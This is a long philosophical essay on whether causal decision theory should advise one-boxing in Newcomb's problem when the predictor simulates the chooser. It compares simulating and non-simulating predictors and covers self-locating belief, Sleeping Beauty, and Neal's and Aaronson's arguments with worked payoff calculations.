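# Should causal decision theory care whether a predictor simulates you?

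## Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory and uncertainty about who you are

Decision theory asks how a person should choose when she does not know everything that affects the outcome. In most textbook cases, the uncertainty is about something like the weather, a roulette wheel or an exam, which doesn't depend on a forecast of her choice. Harder cases involve someone who has already forecast her choice and set the payoffs to fit. Philosophers disagree about what she should do in these cases, partly because they disagree about whether it matters how the forecaster made the forecast.

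Suppose two predictors have each been right 99 times in 100. Each puts a million dollars in a closed box if she expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects you to also take a smaller sum lying beside it. The simulating predictor scans your brain, runs a copy of you on a computer, presents the copy with what looks like the same choice, and records what it does. The non-simulating predictor runs no copy. She studies your decision procedure, much as a mathematician might study a program, and proves what it will choose. If you know which predictor you are facing, does that make any difference to what you should do?

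If the predictor has run a copy of you, and the copy saw what you now see, you have some reason to wonder whether you are the copy. Causal decision theory seems to give different advice to someone who wonders this, even though the boxes, the sums of money and the odds are the same as they would be without a simulation.

### The problem and its payoffs

The choice between the boxes is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. You may take an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take it together with a transparent box that visibly holds $1,000 ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already made her prediction and left. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if she foresaw that you would take it alone, and otherwise it is empty.

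| | She foresaw one-boxing | She foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Your choice cannot affect a past prediction, so the probability *q* that the opaque box is full is the same for both acts. One-boxing is then worth *q* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000, which equals *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of *q*, so you do not need an opinion about what is in the box. On this reasoning, two-boxing would still be better if the predictor were infallible, because both boxes together would still hold $1,000 more than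 the opaque box.

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act for which you would expect the best outcome if you learned that you had chosen it. Here the probability that the box is full changes with the act, because your act is excellent evidence of what the predictor foresaw. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

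One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality by giving one-boxers a better pair of boxes, and that each one-boxer then needlessly leaves $1,000 behind. They can also grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, while insisting that one-boxing itself is a mistake.

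EDT also has a problem case. Suppose that a lesion causes both a fatal cancer and a love of smoking, and that smoking itself is harmless. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives this case the same stakes as Newcomb's problem, with smoking worth $1,000 to you and escaping the cancer worth $1,000,000. Standard EDT advises you not to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion, even though abstaining would not remove it. (Some evidentialists deny that their theory has this consequence.) CDT correctly advises you to smoke. Anyone who thinks that you should smoke here and also take one box in Newcomb's problem therefore has a motive to look for a way to justify one-boxing without changing CDT. The possibility that you are the predictor's copy seems to offer one.

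Others have concluded that we need a new theory. According to functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, you should choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever it is computed, including in a predictor's model of you. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* explains that FDT counts the causal effects that CDT counts, plus some of the correlations that EDT counts, namely those that would be different if your algorithm had a different output. According to updateless decision theory (UDT), you should follow the policy that looks best before your observations, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each act in a type of situation. You value whole histories of the world, and do not ask how things look from your current position in it.

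### Not knowing which one you are

Most uncertainty is about what the world is like. But a hiker with a perfect map can still be lost if the map shows two identical lakes and he can't tell which one he is standing beside. He lacks a self-locating belief, a belief about who, where or when he is in the world.

Philosophers test theories of self-locating belief on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Elga (2000) describes it in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put you to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They briefly wake you once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. After each waking, they give you a drug that makes you forget it. When you wake up, how confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

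Halfers answer 1/2. They argue that you knew beforehand that the coin was fair and that you would wake at least once. You therefore learn nothing about the coin by waking, and should believe what you believed before.

Thirders answer 1/3. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all the wakings would follow heads, and this waking could be any of them. Elga also has an argument that doesn't rely on repetition. Suppose the first waking falls on Monday and the second, if there is one, on Tuesday. You are then in one of three situations: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. The two tails situations feel exactly alike, and the same facts about the world hold in both, so they deserve equal credence. The researchers could toss the coin after Monday's waking, since they need the result only to decide about Tuesday. If they did, and you learned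 that today was Monday, your credence in heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and nobody would have tossed it yet. So Monday after heads and Monday after tails also deserve equal credence. All three credences are therefore equal and sum to 1, so your credence in heads should be 1/3.

Elga concedes that this is an odd belief change, because you go from 1/2 to 1/3 without receiving any evidence that rules out a way the world might be. Halfers regard that as a reason to reject the argument, and the dispute remains unsettled. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, found opinion divided into two camps and argued that both were wrong. The general forms of the two rules matter for predictors because thirding favours worlds in proportion to the number of copies of you they contain, while halfing does not.

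A predictor who might simulate you can put you in Beauty's position. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether CDT, with the right self-locating beliefs, could recommend the policy that looks best before the problem begins. In one of their examples, the predictor tosses a coin. On heads she fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. On tails she runs a copy of you and predicts that you will do what it does, so she is right 75% of the time overall. A halfer gives tails a probability of 1/2 and divides that evenly between original and copy, which makes the chance of being the copy 1/4. A thirder puts it at 1/3. If the predictor is certain to run exactly one copy, both give 1/2, because every possible world then contains one original and one copy.

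### Caring which one you are

Being unsure who you are is different from caring who you are. Decision theorists represent what a person wants by a utility function, which assigns a number to each way things could turn out. On one view, the number should go to a complete history of the world, as an outside observer might write it down. On the other, it should go to a history together with a mark that picks out one individual at one time as "me". Philosophers call a world with such a mark a centred world.

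Suppose that a predictor runs a copy of you and then deletes it, and that the original goes home with $1,000,000. A utility function over histories gives this history a single number. A utility function over marked histories, in which a mark shows who you are, scores it once with the mark on the original, which is a very good outcome, and once with the mark on the copy, which is a bad one. If the two scores differ, you have an indexical preference, which is a preference about what happens to *me*, whoever I turn out to be. A description of the world without a "you are here" mark cannot express this preference.

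An agent can be selfish without having indexical preferences. *Where do selfish values come from?*, a forum essay, lists several ways to design a selfish agent, including writing a detailed description of the agent into a fixed utility function over the world. Such an agent wants the money to go to whoever fits the description. This is selfish enough for most purposes, but it needs no mark. A copy that inherited the utility function would still want the described person to get rich after learning that this person was somebody else, whereas a copy with indexical preferences would stop caring. UDT values whole unmarked histories, so it can accommodate selfishness based on a description but not indexical selfishness.

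This difference affects what a copy would do for its original. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post that defends one-boxing on the ground that you may be the simulation, assumes that an agent who knew it was a simulation would try to benefit its real-world counterpart. The post's author is unsure whether this assumption is reasonable and calls it a possible failure point.

### One rule with different inputs

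The claim that CDT might one-box against one predictor and two-box against another could mean two things, which are easy to confuse. It could mean that CDT's rule changes with the predictor's method, or that a single unchanged rule gives different verdicts because the method changes its inputs. People who first hear the claim tend to suspect a cheat, because it sounds as if CDT had acquired a second rule.

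A theory of the first sort is easy to invent. It could tell agents to maximise evidential expected value against predictors who run copies of them, and causal expected value in all other cases. The exception would need an argument, and it is hard to see what that argument could be.

The second claim is much less strange. It helps to have CDT's rule in front of us, in the version due to David Lewis. Call a full account of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on your present act a dependency hypothesis, and write the possible accounts as K₁, K₂ and so on. The expected utility of an act A is then

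EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ & A),

that is, the utility of doing A if a given hypothesis is true, averaged over the hypotheses according to how probable you find them. In the ordinary Newcomb problem there are two hypotheses. Either the box is full whatever you do, with probability *q*, or it is empty whatever you do, and the formula delivers the $1,000 advantage for two-boxing that we saw above. If you might be the predictor's copy, there is at least one more hypothesis to consider, on which your present act settles what she puts in the box. Adding a hypothesis changes the probabilities and may change the verdict. It does not change the formula.

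CDT's advice already depends on the predictor's method in cases that nobody finds suspicious. Suppose that, a week before you face the boxes, someone offers you a contract that binds you to take only one. If the predictor has yet to study you, signing will cause her to expect one-boxing, so CDT recommends that you sign. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an agent who follows CDT would eagerly accept. Now suppose instead that the predictor formed her view by inspecting your DNA at birth, a case that Cooper and colleagues mention. Signing comes decades too late to affect her prediction, so CDT recommends that you refuse. The advice differs because the predictor's method determines what your signature can cause.

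The confusion between the two claims appears in the discussion beneath *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*. One reader objected that CDT takes it as an axiom that you can't influence the prediction, so a theory that accepted backward causation would no longer be CDT. The author replied that the argument involves no backward causation. The copy chooses first, the predictor then acts on what the copy did, and the original chooses last, but you don't know whether you are the copy or the original. Another participant added that this kind of ignorance is fairly common. For example, you might know from family lore that you descend from a famous person without knowing whether you are the grandchild or the great-grandchild, and nobody thinks this is a problem for CDT.

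The reply answers the charge of backward causation, but it does not show that you should take seriously the possibility of being the copy, or that the copy would care what happens to you. The serious disagreement is about these beliefs and preferences, which are inputs to causal decision theory.

There are three positions on whether a predictor's use of simulation should affect your choice. The first is that unmodified CDT recommends one-boxing against a predictor who simulates you, because you may be the copy whose choice determines what goes in the box, but two-boxing against an equally accurate predictor who runs no copy. The second, method-independence, is that you should make the same choice against any two predictors who offer the same payoffs and have the same dependence function, however each makes her forecast. A dependence function specifies what a predictor does for each policy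 you might have. The third is that a person with indexical preferences can have good reason to treat simulating and non-simulating predictors differently, since only a simulating predictor creates a second individual whom "me" might refer to.

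## How predicting by simulation differs from predicting by other means

The argument that you may be the predictor's copy applies only if the predictor makes copies. Before we weigh it, we need to know how such a predictor differs from one who reaches the same forecast another way. Nobody can follow a human deliberation step by step, so we begin with a chooser simple enough to follow completely.

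### Five ways to forecast one program

Suppose the chooser is a small program that takes three numbers: the sum in the transparent box, the sum that may be in the opaque box, and how many of the predictor's last 100 forecasts were right. Given $1,000, $1,000,000 and 99, the program runs through 100 hypothetical rounds of one-boxing and adds $1,000,000 for each round in which the predictor is right, for a total of $99,000,000. It then runs through 100 hypothetical rounds of two-boxing and adds $1,000 for each round, plus $1,000,000 for each round in which the predictor is wrong, for a total of $1,100,000. It compares the totals and returns "one box". An evidentialist would approve of this procedure and a causalist would not, but their disagreement doesn't affect the problem of forecasting what the program returns.

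Five predictors all forecast the answer correctly. It will be easier to keep track of them if they have names.

The runner is a simulating predictor. She copies the program onto a second machine, gives the copy the same three numbers, lets it work through its 200 rounds and reads its output, "one box". If the chooser were a person, the runner would also have to mislead the copy. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes this explicit. The predictor has made no prediction about the copy, but she tells the copy that she has, because otherwise it would face a different problem from the original's.

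The prover reads the code without running it. If *k* is the number of correct forecasts, the one-boxing total is *k* × $1,000,000 and the two-boxing total is (100 − *k*) × $1,000,000 + 100 × $1,000. One-boxing therefore has the larger total whenever *k* is above 50.05. Since 99 is above 50.05, she concludes that the program will return "one box". Nothing in the proof receives the three numbers and then makes a choice.

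The abridger has a one-line program that returns "one box" if *k* is at least 51 and "both" otherwise. She knows from the prover's result that it always agrees with the original program as long as the sums of money stay the same, so she runs it on the number 99. The program she runs responds to the predictor's record just as the chooser does, but it skips everything the chooser does in between.

The archivist looks up an old result. The program's makers tested it in March on the same three numbers and stored the answer.

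The profiler predicts from the label on the machine's casing. She has never seen the code, but she knows that nearly all machines with this label take one box. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes how a predictor could do the same with people, by sorting them into categories, such as people with a college education and high blood pressure, and predicting whichever choice had been more common in the category.

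We can ask three questions about each predictor. Does her process contain something that could have the same evidence as the chooser and wonder who it is? Does an act performed inside the process cause the forecast? And would the forecast have changed if the decision procedure had been different, say because the makers had written a program that always returns "both"?

Strictly speaking, the answer to the question about wondering is no in all five cases, because a program this small can't wonder about anything. The chooser can't either, so we should look instead for a second run of the whole deliberation on the same inputs. If we replaced the program with a person, that is where a second deliberator would appear.

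| Predictor | Does the process contain a deliberator with the chooser's evidence? | Does an act inside the process cause the forecast? | Would a different procedure have changed the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prover | No | No | Yes |
| Abridger | Doubtful: the short program takes in the evidence but skips the deliberation | Only if a one-line comparison counts as an act | Yes, provided she checks that the two programs agree |
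| Archivist | Not today, but the March run was one | Yes, if we count the March run as part of the process | Yes, unless the procedure has changed since March |
| Profiler | No | No | Not if the label would have stayed the same |

The archivist's last answer depends on what we imagine changing. If the makers had written a different program in the first place, the March test would have had a different result. If they had swapped the program in June, the archivist would still have read out March's answer, and she would have been wrong. The profiler would have been wrong in either case if only this one machine had been different. (Predictors who go by genes or nationality raise harder versions of this problem.)

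With the prover, the forecast can vary with the decision procedure even though nothing in the forecasting process deliberates or acts. A choice can also cause the forecast even when the chooser knows he isn't making that choice now. Suppose the archivist has a record of what a person chose in March. The person can see from a calendar that it is October, so he knows he is not making the March choice now, but that choice still caused today's forecast.

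A simulation can also deliberate without acting. Cooper and colleagues point out that if an agent randomises and a predictor has its source code, the predictor might run the code once and compute the probability of each act without waiting to see which one comes out. Suppose our program's last step is to take one box with probability 0.8. The runner could stop the copy just before that step and write down 0.8, and the copy would have completed its deliberation on the chooser's evidence without making a choice.

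These differences matter because decision theories depend on different columns of the table. A causal decision theorist can argue that she may be inside the predictor's process only if that process contains a deliberator who has her evidence and whose act causes the forecast. Functional decision theory requires only that the forecast depend on what the procedure returns, so a predictor that proves what the procedure will return meets the requirement as well as one that runs it.

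### Does a reliable predictor have to simulate?

Most statements of Newcomb's problem don't specify how the predictor works. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* claims that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator. If that is true, you should take seriously the possibility that you are a copy whenever you meet a reliable predictor, even if nobody has mentioned a simulation.

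The author argues that a reliable predictor must be able to predict every process in your head that you could use to decide how many boxes to take. If there were one she couldn't predict, you could let it make the decision, and she would have to guess. The post's example is a person who decides "at random". People are poor at producing random choices, but their attempts draw on so much of the brain's internal state that the author thinks a predictor who couldn't simulate most of the brain would do too badly to count as reliable.

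*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) similarly concludes that anyone who can reliably predict whether you will take one box or two must have a simulation of you detailed enough to be another copy of you. It calls this prediction problem "you-complete", adapting a term from computer science. A problem is complete for a class of problems if it belongs to the class and solving it would be enough to solve all the others.

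Both arguments have a gap, because they infer what a predictor must be able to handle from what a chooser could do. A predictor's reliability depends on what people actually do when they face her, and few of them have any motive to randomise. As Neal observes, the usual arguments lead people to prefer either one box or two, and somebody who was indifferent could just pick. (Nozick dealt with randomisers by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for them, a restriction Neal finds unmotivated.) If hardly anyone randomises, a predictor who can't predict randomisers will still have an excellent record. Similarly, you-completeness is a feature of a whole family of cases, and a family that is hard in general can have many easy members, such as predicting somebody who has published three papers defending one-boxing.

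A predictor can also sometimes work out your choice without simulating you, even when you don't yet know it yourself. Neal suggests that you could choose effectively at random, from your own point of view, by taking one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You probably don't know whether the sum is even until you work it out. But a predictor who knows your plan and your number can add up the digits herself, and doing so doesn't simulate you. Finding out that you would adopt this plan may be much harder, and might require a detailed model of your thinking.

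If our program contained a routine that had no effect on its answer, the prover could see this from the code and ignore the routine. If the answer depended on the routine and she knew no shortcut, she might have to run it. She would then be running a part of the chooser that generates digits and doesn't deliberate about boxes.

Whether human deliberation has a shortcut good enough for near-perfect prediction is an empirical question. Neal thinks it has none, and argues that only a predictor who simulated people's thoughts could be almost always right about them. According to his earlier paper, *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, she would need very accurate measurements of the relevant aspects of a person's brain and a computer powerful enough to simulate that person's mental processes. The paper adds that this may be impossible in principle if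 quantum effects are crucial to how the brain works, because nobody can copy a quantum state without destroying the original. If simulation is impossible and there is no shortcut, there could be no near-perfect predictors of people.

Neal's claim is plausible, but it concerns near-perfect accuracy, and EDT and CDT already disagree when the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Groups of people differ in almost every measured habit, and Neal thinks it practically certain that they also differ in how often they one-box. A profiler with ordinary biographical information could therefore do substantially better than that threshold.

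The predictor's task is harder because you know things about yourself that she doesn't. Neal describes a case where she sorts people into two equal groups and is right 70% of the time. You also have a trait that she ignores, which you share with 20% of people, and you have no prior opinion about how any of these groups choose. You should give her a 56% chance of being right about you, while someone without the trait should give her about 73%. EDT still recommends one box at either figure.

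The predictor also has to keep her method secret. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant's classmates, also philosophy students, plainly favour two-boxing. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides, so she isn't facing Newcomb's problem.

The post's claim is therefore reasonable for a human who faces a nearly infallible predictor and knows nothing about the predictor's method. It fails for programs with readable code and for predictors who are good but not nearly infallible. It also doesn't help someone who has learned that his predictor is a prover, because it only covers what to guess when you don't know the method.

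### Consciousness and evidence

A different objection assumes that the predictor is perfect. It comes from a reply to *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics*, a question Chris Leong posted on the forum LessWrong. Leong asked whether a theory of what would have followed if your decision procedure had returned something else would also settle how to reason about who you are. One respondent described a case in which you can see a very large pile of money, which you are offered if and only if you are the sort of person who would take most of it but not all. When you are standing in front of the pile, it is hard to see why you shouldn't take everything. The respondent suggested that you have to be "skeptical of whether you're in a simulation".

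Another participant disliked this way of putting it because it makes decision theory depend on functionalism, the controversial view that whether a system has a mind depends on how it works, not what it is made of. It might also be possible to predict someone perfectly without simulating him in enough detail to produce anything conscious.

The prover shows that this is possible for small programs, but nobody knows whether it is possible for people. Neal claims that if functionalism is true, a simulation accurate enough for near-perfect prediction will be conscious, and its experience will be indistinguishable from a real person's. This does not settle the case of an abridger who predicts a person, because some functionalists think that a mind depends on the organisation of the steps between input and output, and the abridger has removed most of those steps.

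Cooper and colleagues mention a test that ignores the steps and looks only at behaviour. They suggest that if you believe something will act exactly as you do, perhaps you should treat it as an exact copy of yourself, even if the predictor has not literally simulated you. This test is too easy to pass. When a perfect predictor writes "one box" on a slip of paper, the slip matches your choice, but you have no reason to think you might be the slip. A stricter test would require the thing to respond as you would across a range of situations. The slip would fail, but the abridger's one-line program would pass, at least for different values of *k*, so even the stricter test seems too generous.

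A weaker suggestion is that if a process's result depends on yours, you must have been run somewhere in that process's history. This fits the archivist, whose record goes back to the March test, but not the prover, who may have studied a program that nobody has ever run.

Suppose that the runner simulates you and that her copy is not conscious. The copy still receives the same information, goes through the same steps and returns an answer that determines what she puts in the box. Consciousness makes no difference to these causal facts, but it can matter to what you should believe about which one you are, and perhaps to what you care about.

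Suppose you are certain that you are conscious and that no simulation is. You can then infer that you are the original, and CDT will recommend taking both boxes. But the copy goes through the same steps, including "I am conscious, so I am not the copy", and also outputs "both", so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. Whether your inference is better than the copy's depends on what counts as evidence. If your experience is itself part of your evidence, you know something the copy doesn't, and your inference is sound. If evidence includes only information that can affect your reasoning, you and the copy have the same evidence, and you can't use it to work out which one you are.

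Even a fully conscious copy must have the same evidence as you if you are to doubt which of the two you are. Suppose that the copy's room has a red SIMULATION sign on the wall. You see no sign, so you know that you aren't the copy. A runner who wants to leave you in doubt must therefore copy your surroundings as well as your brain. Neal notes that she would have to simulate your physical environment, perhaps including the coins you flip. In another of his examples, a chooser develops a headache while deliberating. If the simulation left out headaches, anyone who had one would know that he was real.

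Cooper and colleagues distinguish exact copies, which have all the same observations as you, from decision-theoretic copies, which need only act as you do in all relevant situations. On the ordinary understanding of self-locating belief, only an exact copy gives you a reason to doubt who you are. A decision-theoretic copy that can see the red sign might still choose as you do, and the runner could use it to predict you.

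### Simulation and theory in psychology

Philosophers of psychology also disagree about whether ordinary people predict one another by simulation. According to the "theory theory", you apply a body of largely unspoken information about how minds work. According to simulation theory, you use your own mind as a model of the other person's. Jane Heal, who defends a version of simulation theory, compares this to testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel.

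Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, complain that the word "simulation" covers so many different processes that it "picks out no natural or theoretically interesting category". To predict what a colleague will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789, you can do the sum yourself, which puts you in his actual situation. Nobody doubts that people sometimes do this. To predict whether a friend will accept a job, you might feed imaginary beliefs and desires into your own decision-making and treat the result as a forecast instead of acting on it. This requires extra mental machinery, including some way of producing pretend beliefs, and it is much less clear that people have it. You could also combine simulation with theory, by simulating how your friend's beliefs would change when she heard some news and then using a theory to work out what she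 would do.

Stich and Nichols think that specific versions of the simulation hypothesis are testable. If you predict people by theory, a gap in your knowledge of psychology should lead to mistakes. If you predict them by running your own decision-making on pretend inputs, the gap shouldn't matter, provided your mind works like theirs and you have the right inputs. In an experiment by Langer, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket asked a higher price for it than people who had been handed one. Viewers who watched a videotape of someone in one of these situations did not predict the difference. Loewenstein and Adler asked people to imagine owning a mug and predict what they would sell it for. Once they were given the mug, people asked for more than they had predicted.

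Stich and Nichols think these results favour theory. They accept Heal's point that false beliefs can also distort a simulation, for instance by giving it the wrong inputs, so the experiments don't by themselves refute simulation theory. Heal concedes that the results are a problem for the simple version of simulation theory.

The complaint about the word also applies to Newcomb's problem. The runner, the abridger and a runner who stops the copy before it acts could all claim to be simulating the chooser, but their answers in the table differ. If you know only that a predictor "simulates" you, you don't know whether her process contains a deliberator with your evidence. The point about ignorance applies here too, since the runner can predict the choice without understanding the program at all, whereas the prover's forecast depends on her algebra being correct.

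The psychological dispute is less helpful on whether you might be the simulation. Cooper and colleagues find it unclear how that literature bears on the idea that prediction makes you uncertain who you are. The connection is hard to draw because a friend who imagines your decision uses her own mind and doesn't lose track of who she is. Stich and Nichols remark that a simulated belief can't have all the causes and effects of a real one, because then it would be real. The beliefs of the runner's copy come close to having them all. The copy doesn't pretend to believe that there are two boxes in front of it, and it doesn't treat its decision as imaginary. So even if people do predict one another by simulation, you need not wonder whether you exist only in a friend's imagination when she predicts what you will do.

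## The case for choosing differently when the predictor simulates you

The statistician Radford Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson both concluded that you should take one box if you know that the predictor simulates you and that the simulated copy has the same evidence as you. They also both concluded that you can do so without giving up causal reasoning.

Neal seems to have had the idea first. According to his *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, finished in 2006, he had written a paper about it twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. Aaronson put the argument on his blog in November 2005, and somebody calling himself Count Iblis posted it independently a month later. Philosophers had already come close. In 1979, David Lewis called simulation the prime example of a predictive process. He wrote that you could find out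 whether he would take his thousand by putting a replica of him in a replica of his predicament. Neal finds it strange that people could describe this method without noticing that the person choosing might be the replica.

### Aaronson's copy and Neal's copy

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He then imagines you in front of the boxes, annoyed by the predictor's condescension. It reminds you of Andrew, a counsellor at Camp Kirkville who once scolded you for hiding candy bars. You count the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", get 27, and take one box because 27 is odd. To foresee this, a predictor would need to know about the camp, the counsellor, the candy bars and anything else that might have crossed your mind. By Aaronson's definition, she would then have another you inside her. You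 can't prove that you are the real one by pinching yourself, because the other you would do the same.

Aaronson said this let him be an "intellectually-fulfilled one-boxer", who takes the million and still believes that the future doesn't affect the past. His later essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* repeats the argument and asks, "who's to say that you're not 'actually' the simulation?"

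Neal reaches the same conclusion without the definition, from the functionalist premise that an accurate simulation of you would be conscious and have experiences just like yours.

The two versions differ on what to do about the prover, who predicts your choice without running you. When a reader objected that prediction might not require a complete emulation, Aaronson replied that he was defining a complete emulation as anything that can predict your behaviour. By that definition, the prover has a copy of you just as the runner does, so Aaronson has no reason to treat them differently. His post therefore supports one-boxing against reliable predictors in general. Neal, by contrast, thinks CDT is right to recommend two boxes against a profiler and one box against a runner.

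### Two choosers and two decisions

With a runner, events happen in this order:

1. The predictor scans the original.
2. She starts the copy in a simulated room and tells it that she has already made her prediction.
3. The copy chooses.
4. She fills the real opaque box if the copy took one box, leaves it empty if the copy took both, and ends the simulation.
5. The original enters the real room, and she tells him that she has already made her prediction.
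6. The original chooses and goes home with the money.

(The copy has to finish before the original starts, so the simulation must run faster than real life. If it can't, Neal suggests slowing the original down by putting him in a strong gravitational field, though he admits that this is utterly impractical.)

Every cause here comes before its effect. The copy's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. The original's choice determines whether he takes home one box or two, but has no effect on what is in them. Neither choice causes the other, since the original never learns what the copy did. In a comment on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, Neal said that nobody has to regard the two decisions as "entangled". You can treat the original and the copy as two people making separate decisions, which will probably match if the simulation is good.

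This claim is more modest than the one functional decision theorists make. Cooper and colleagues point out that an agent who might be a simulation can influence either the prediction or the real choice, but not both, whereas theories like FDT treat the agent as influencing both.

Neal also observed that people often have to act without knowing whether someone else has already decided. Suppose you are writing to a committee in support of a friend's job application, and you don't know whether the committee has met. Your letter may get your friend the job if it hasn't, but you will waste a stamp if it has. Under CDT, you should weigh the cost of the stamp against the chance that the letter arrives in time, and nobody would say you were trying to change the past by posting it. The $1,000 in the runner's version of Newcomb's problem corresponds to the cost of the stamp.

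### How much one-boxing gains

The next table, which follows one in Neal's paper, shows what the original receives in each of the four situations you might be in.

| Your situation | You take one box | You take both | Gain from taking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are the original, and the copy took one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| You are the original, and the copy took both | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
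| You are the copy, and the original will take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | +$1,000,000 |
| You are the copy, and the original will take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | +$1,000,000 |

The usual argument for two-boxing is that it does better whatever the predictor has done. It still does better in the first two rows, but it does much worse in the other two, so CDT has to consider how likely they are. If *c* is your credence that you are the copy, the expected gain from taking one box is

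*c* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *c*) × $1,000.

When *c* is 1/2, the gain is $500,000 − $500 = $499,500. The gain doesn't depend on what your counterpart does, because it is the same in both of the original's rows and the same in both of the copy's. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* assumes your counterpart is equally likely to take one box or two, but any other probabilities would give the same gain.

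CDT is indifferent when *c* × $1,000,000 = (1 − *c*) × $1,000, where *c* is your credence that you are the simulation. This gives *c* = 1/1001, so CDT recommends one box if you think there is more than about a 0.1% chance that you are the simulation. *Outside the Box*, an article from the physics institute FQxI, reports the resolution as advice to always assume that you are the simulation, which is much stronger than the argument requires. Even if you are 99% sure that you are not the simulation, you have a good causal reason to take one box.

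EDT also recommends one box here, but it calculates the gain as $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy. For a nearly perfect predictor, that is about twice CDT's figure of $499,500. Neal explains that CDT counts the effects of a single decision, while EDT also counts the good news that your counterpart has probably made the same one.

These calculations all assume that if you are the copy, you still value the money that goes to the original. Aaronson says in a comment on *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* that learning you might be the simulation should change what you do, but your goal should still be the real you's earnings. If the copy doesn't care what the original gets, only the first two rows matter, and CDT recommends both boxes. With a credence of 1/2 that you are the copy, though, CDT favours one box as long as the copy values each dollar the original gets at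 more than a tenth of a cent. Neal's 2006 paper also notes that if you had planned to give the money to charity, the copy would want the charity to have it for the same reasons you do.

### A predictor who sometimes simulates

The 75% accurate predictor from Cooper and colleagues simulates you only if her coin lands tails. A halfer has credence 1/4 in being the copy, so one-boxing has an expected gain over two-boxing of 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250. A thirder has credence 1/3, so the expected gain is 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667.

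Now suppose a profiler is also right 75% of the time, whichever choice people make. She bases her predictions on facts such as your age, degree and taste in music, and has never run a simulation that could wonder whether it was the real you.

| Predictor who is right 75% of the time | Credence that you are a copy | Gain from one-boxing according to CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates you on tails (halfer) | 1/4 | +$249,250 |
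| Simulates you on tails (thirder) | 1/3 | about +$332,667 |
| Profiler | 0 | −$1,000 |

Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000 against either predictor. A causal decision theorist takes one box from the predictor who tosses coins but both boxes from the profiler.

The halfer and the thirder disagree here about the size of the gain but agree on what to do. They can disagree on what to do only if simulations are very rare. Suppose the predictor simulates you with probability *s* and otherwise fills the box at random. Each should take one box if their credence in being the copy is above 1/1001. The thirder's credence is *s*/(1 + *s*), so he takes one box when *s* is above 1/1000. The predictor is then right more than 50.05% of the time, which is also the accuracy above which EDT recommends one box. The halfer's credence is *s*/2, so he takes one box only when *s* is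 above 2/1001, or about one game in 500.

Running more copies makes the argument more complicated. In one of Neal's examples, the predictor runs three simulations and goes with the majority. Your chance of being a copy rises to 3/4, but as a copy you affect the prediction only if the other two copies disagree. If everyone takes one box with probability *p*, this happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and one-boxing gains

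3/4 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

If you were certain that all your counterparts would take one box, your own choice couldn't affect the prediction, so you would prefer to take both. Neal finds that taking one box with a probability of about 0.99983 satisfies CDT, and that an outside observer would recommend the same policy. It earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. He thinks this difference matters because it refutes the idea that you and your copies should count as one person who must make one choice.

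If *p* is 0, the other two copies never disagree, so the formula gives a gain of −$250 and you have no reason to start one-boxing. A causal decision theorist who expects all her counterparts to take both boxes will therefore do the same and get only $1,000. This can't happen when there is only one copy, because that copy's choice always settles the prediction. The claim that CDT recommends one box against a simulating predictor therefore holds for one simulation, but for several it depends on what you expect your copies to do.

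### What the predictor can tell you

You would be told that the predictor has already made her prediction whether you were the original or the simulated copy, so hearing it gives you no information about which one you are. When whoever runs the simulation says it to the copy, it is false. This answers the objection that you can't affect the prediction because the predictor has told you she has already made it.

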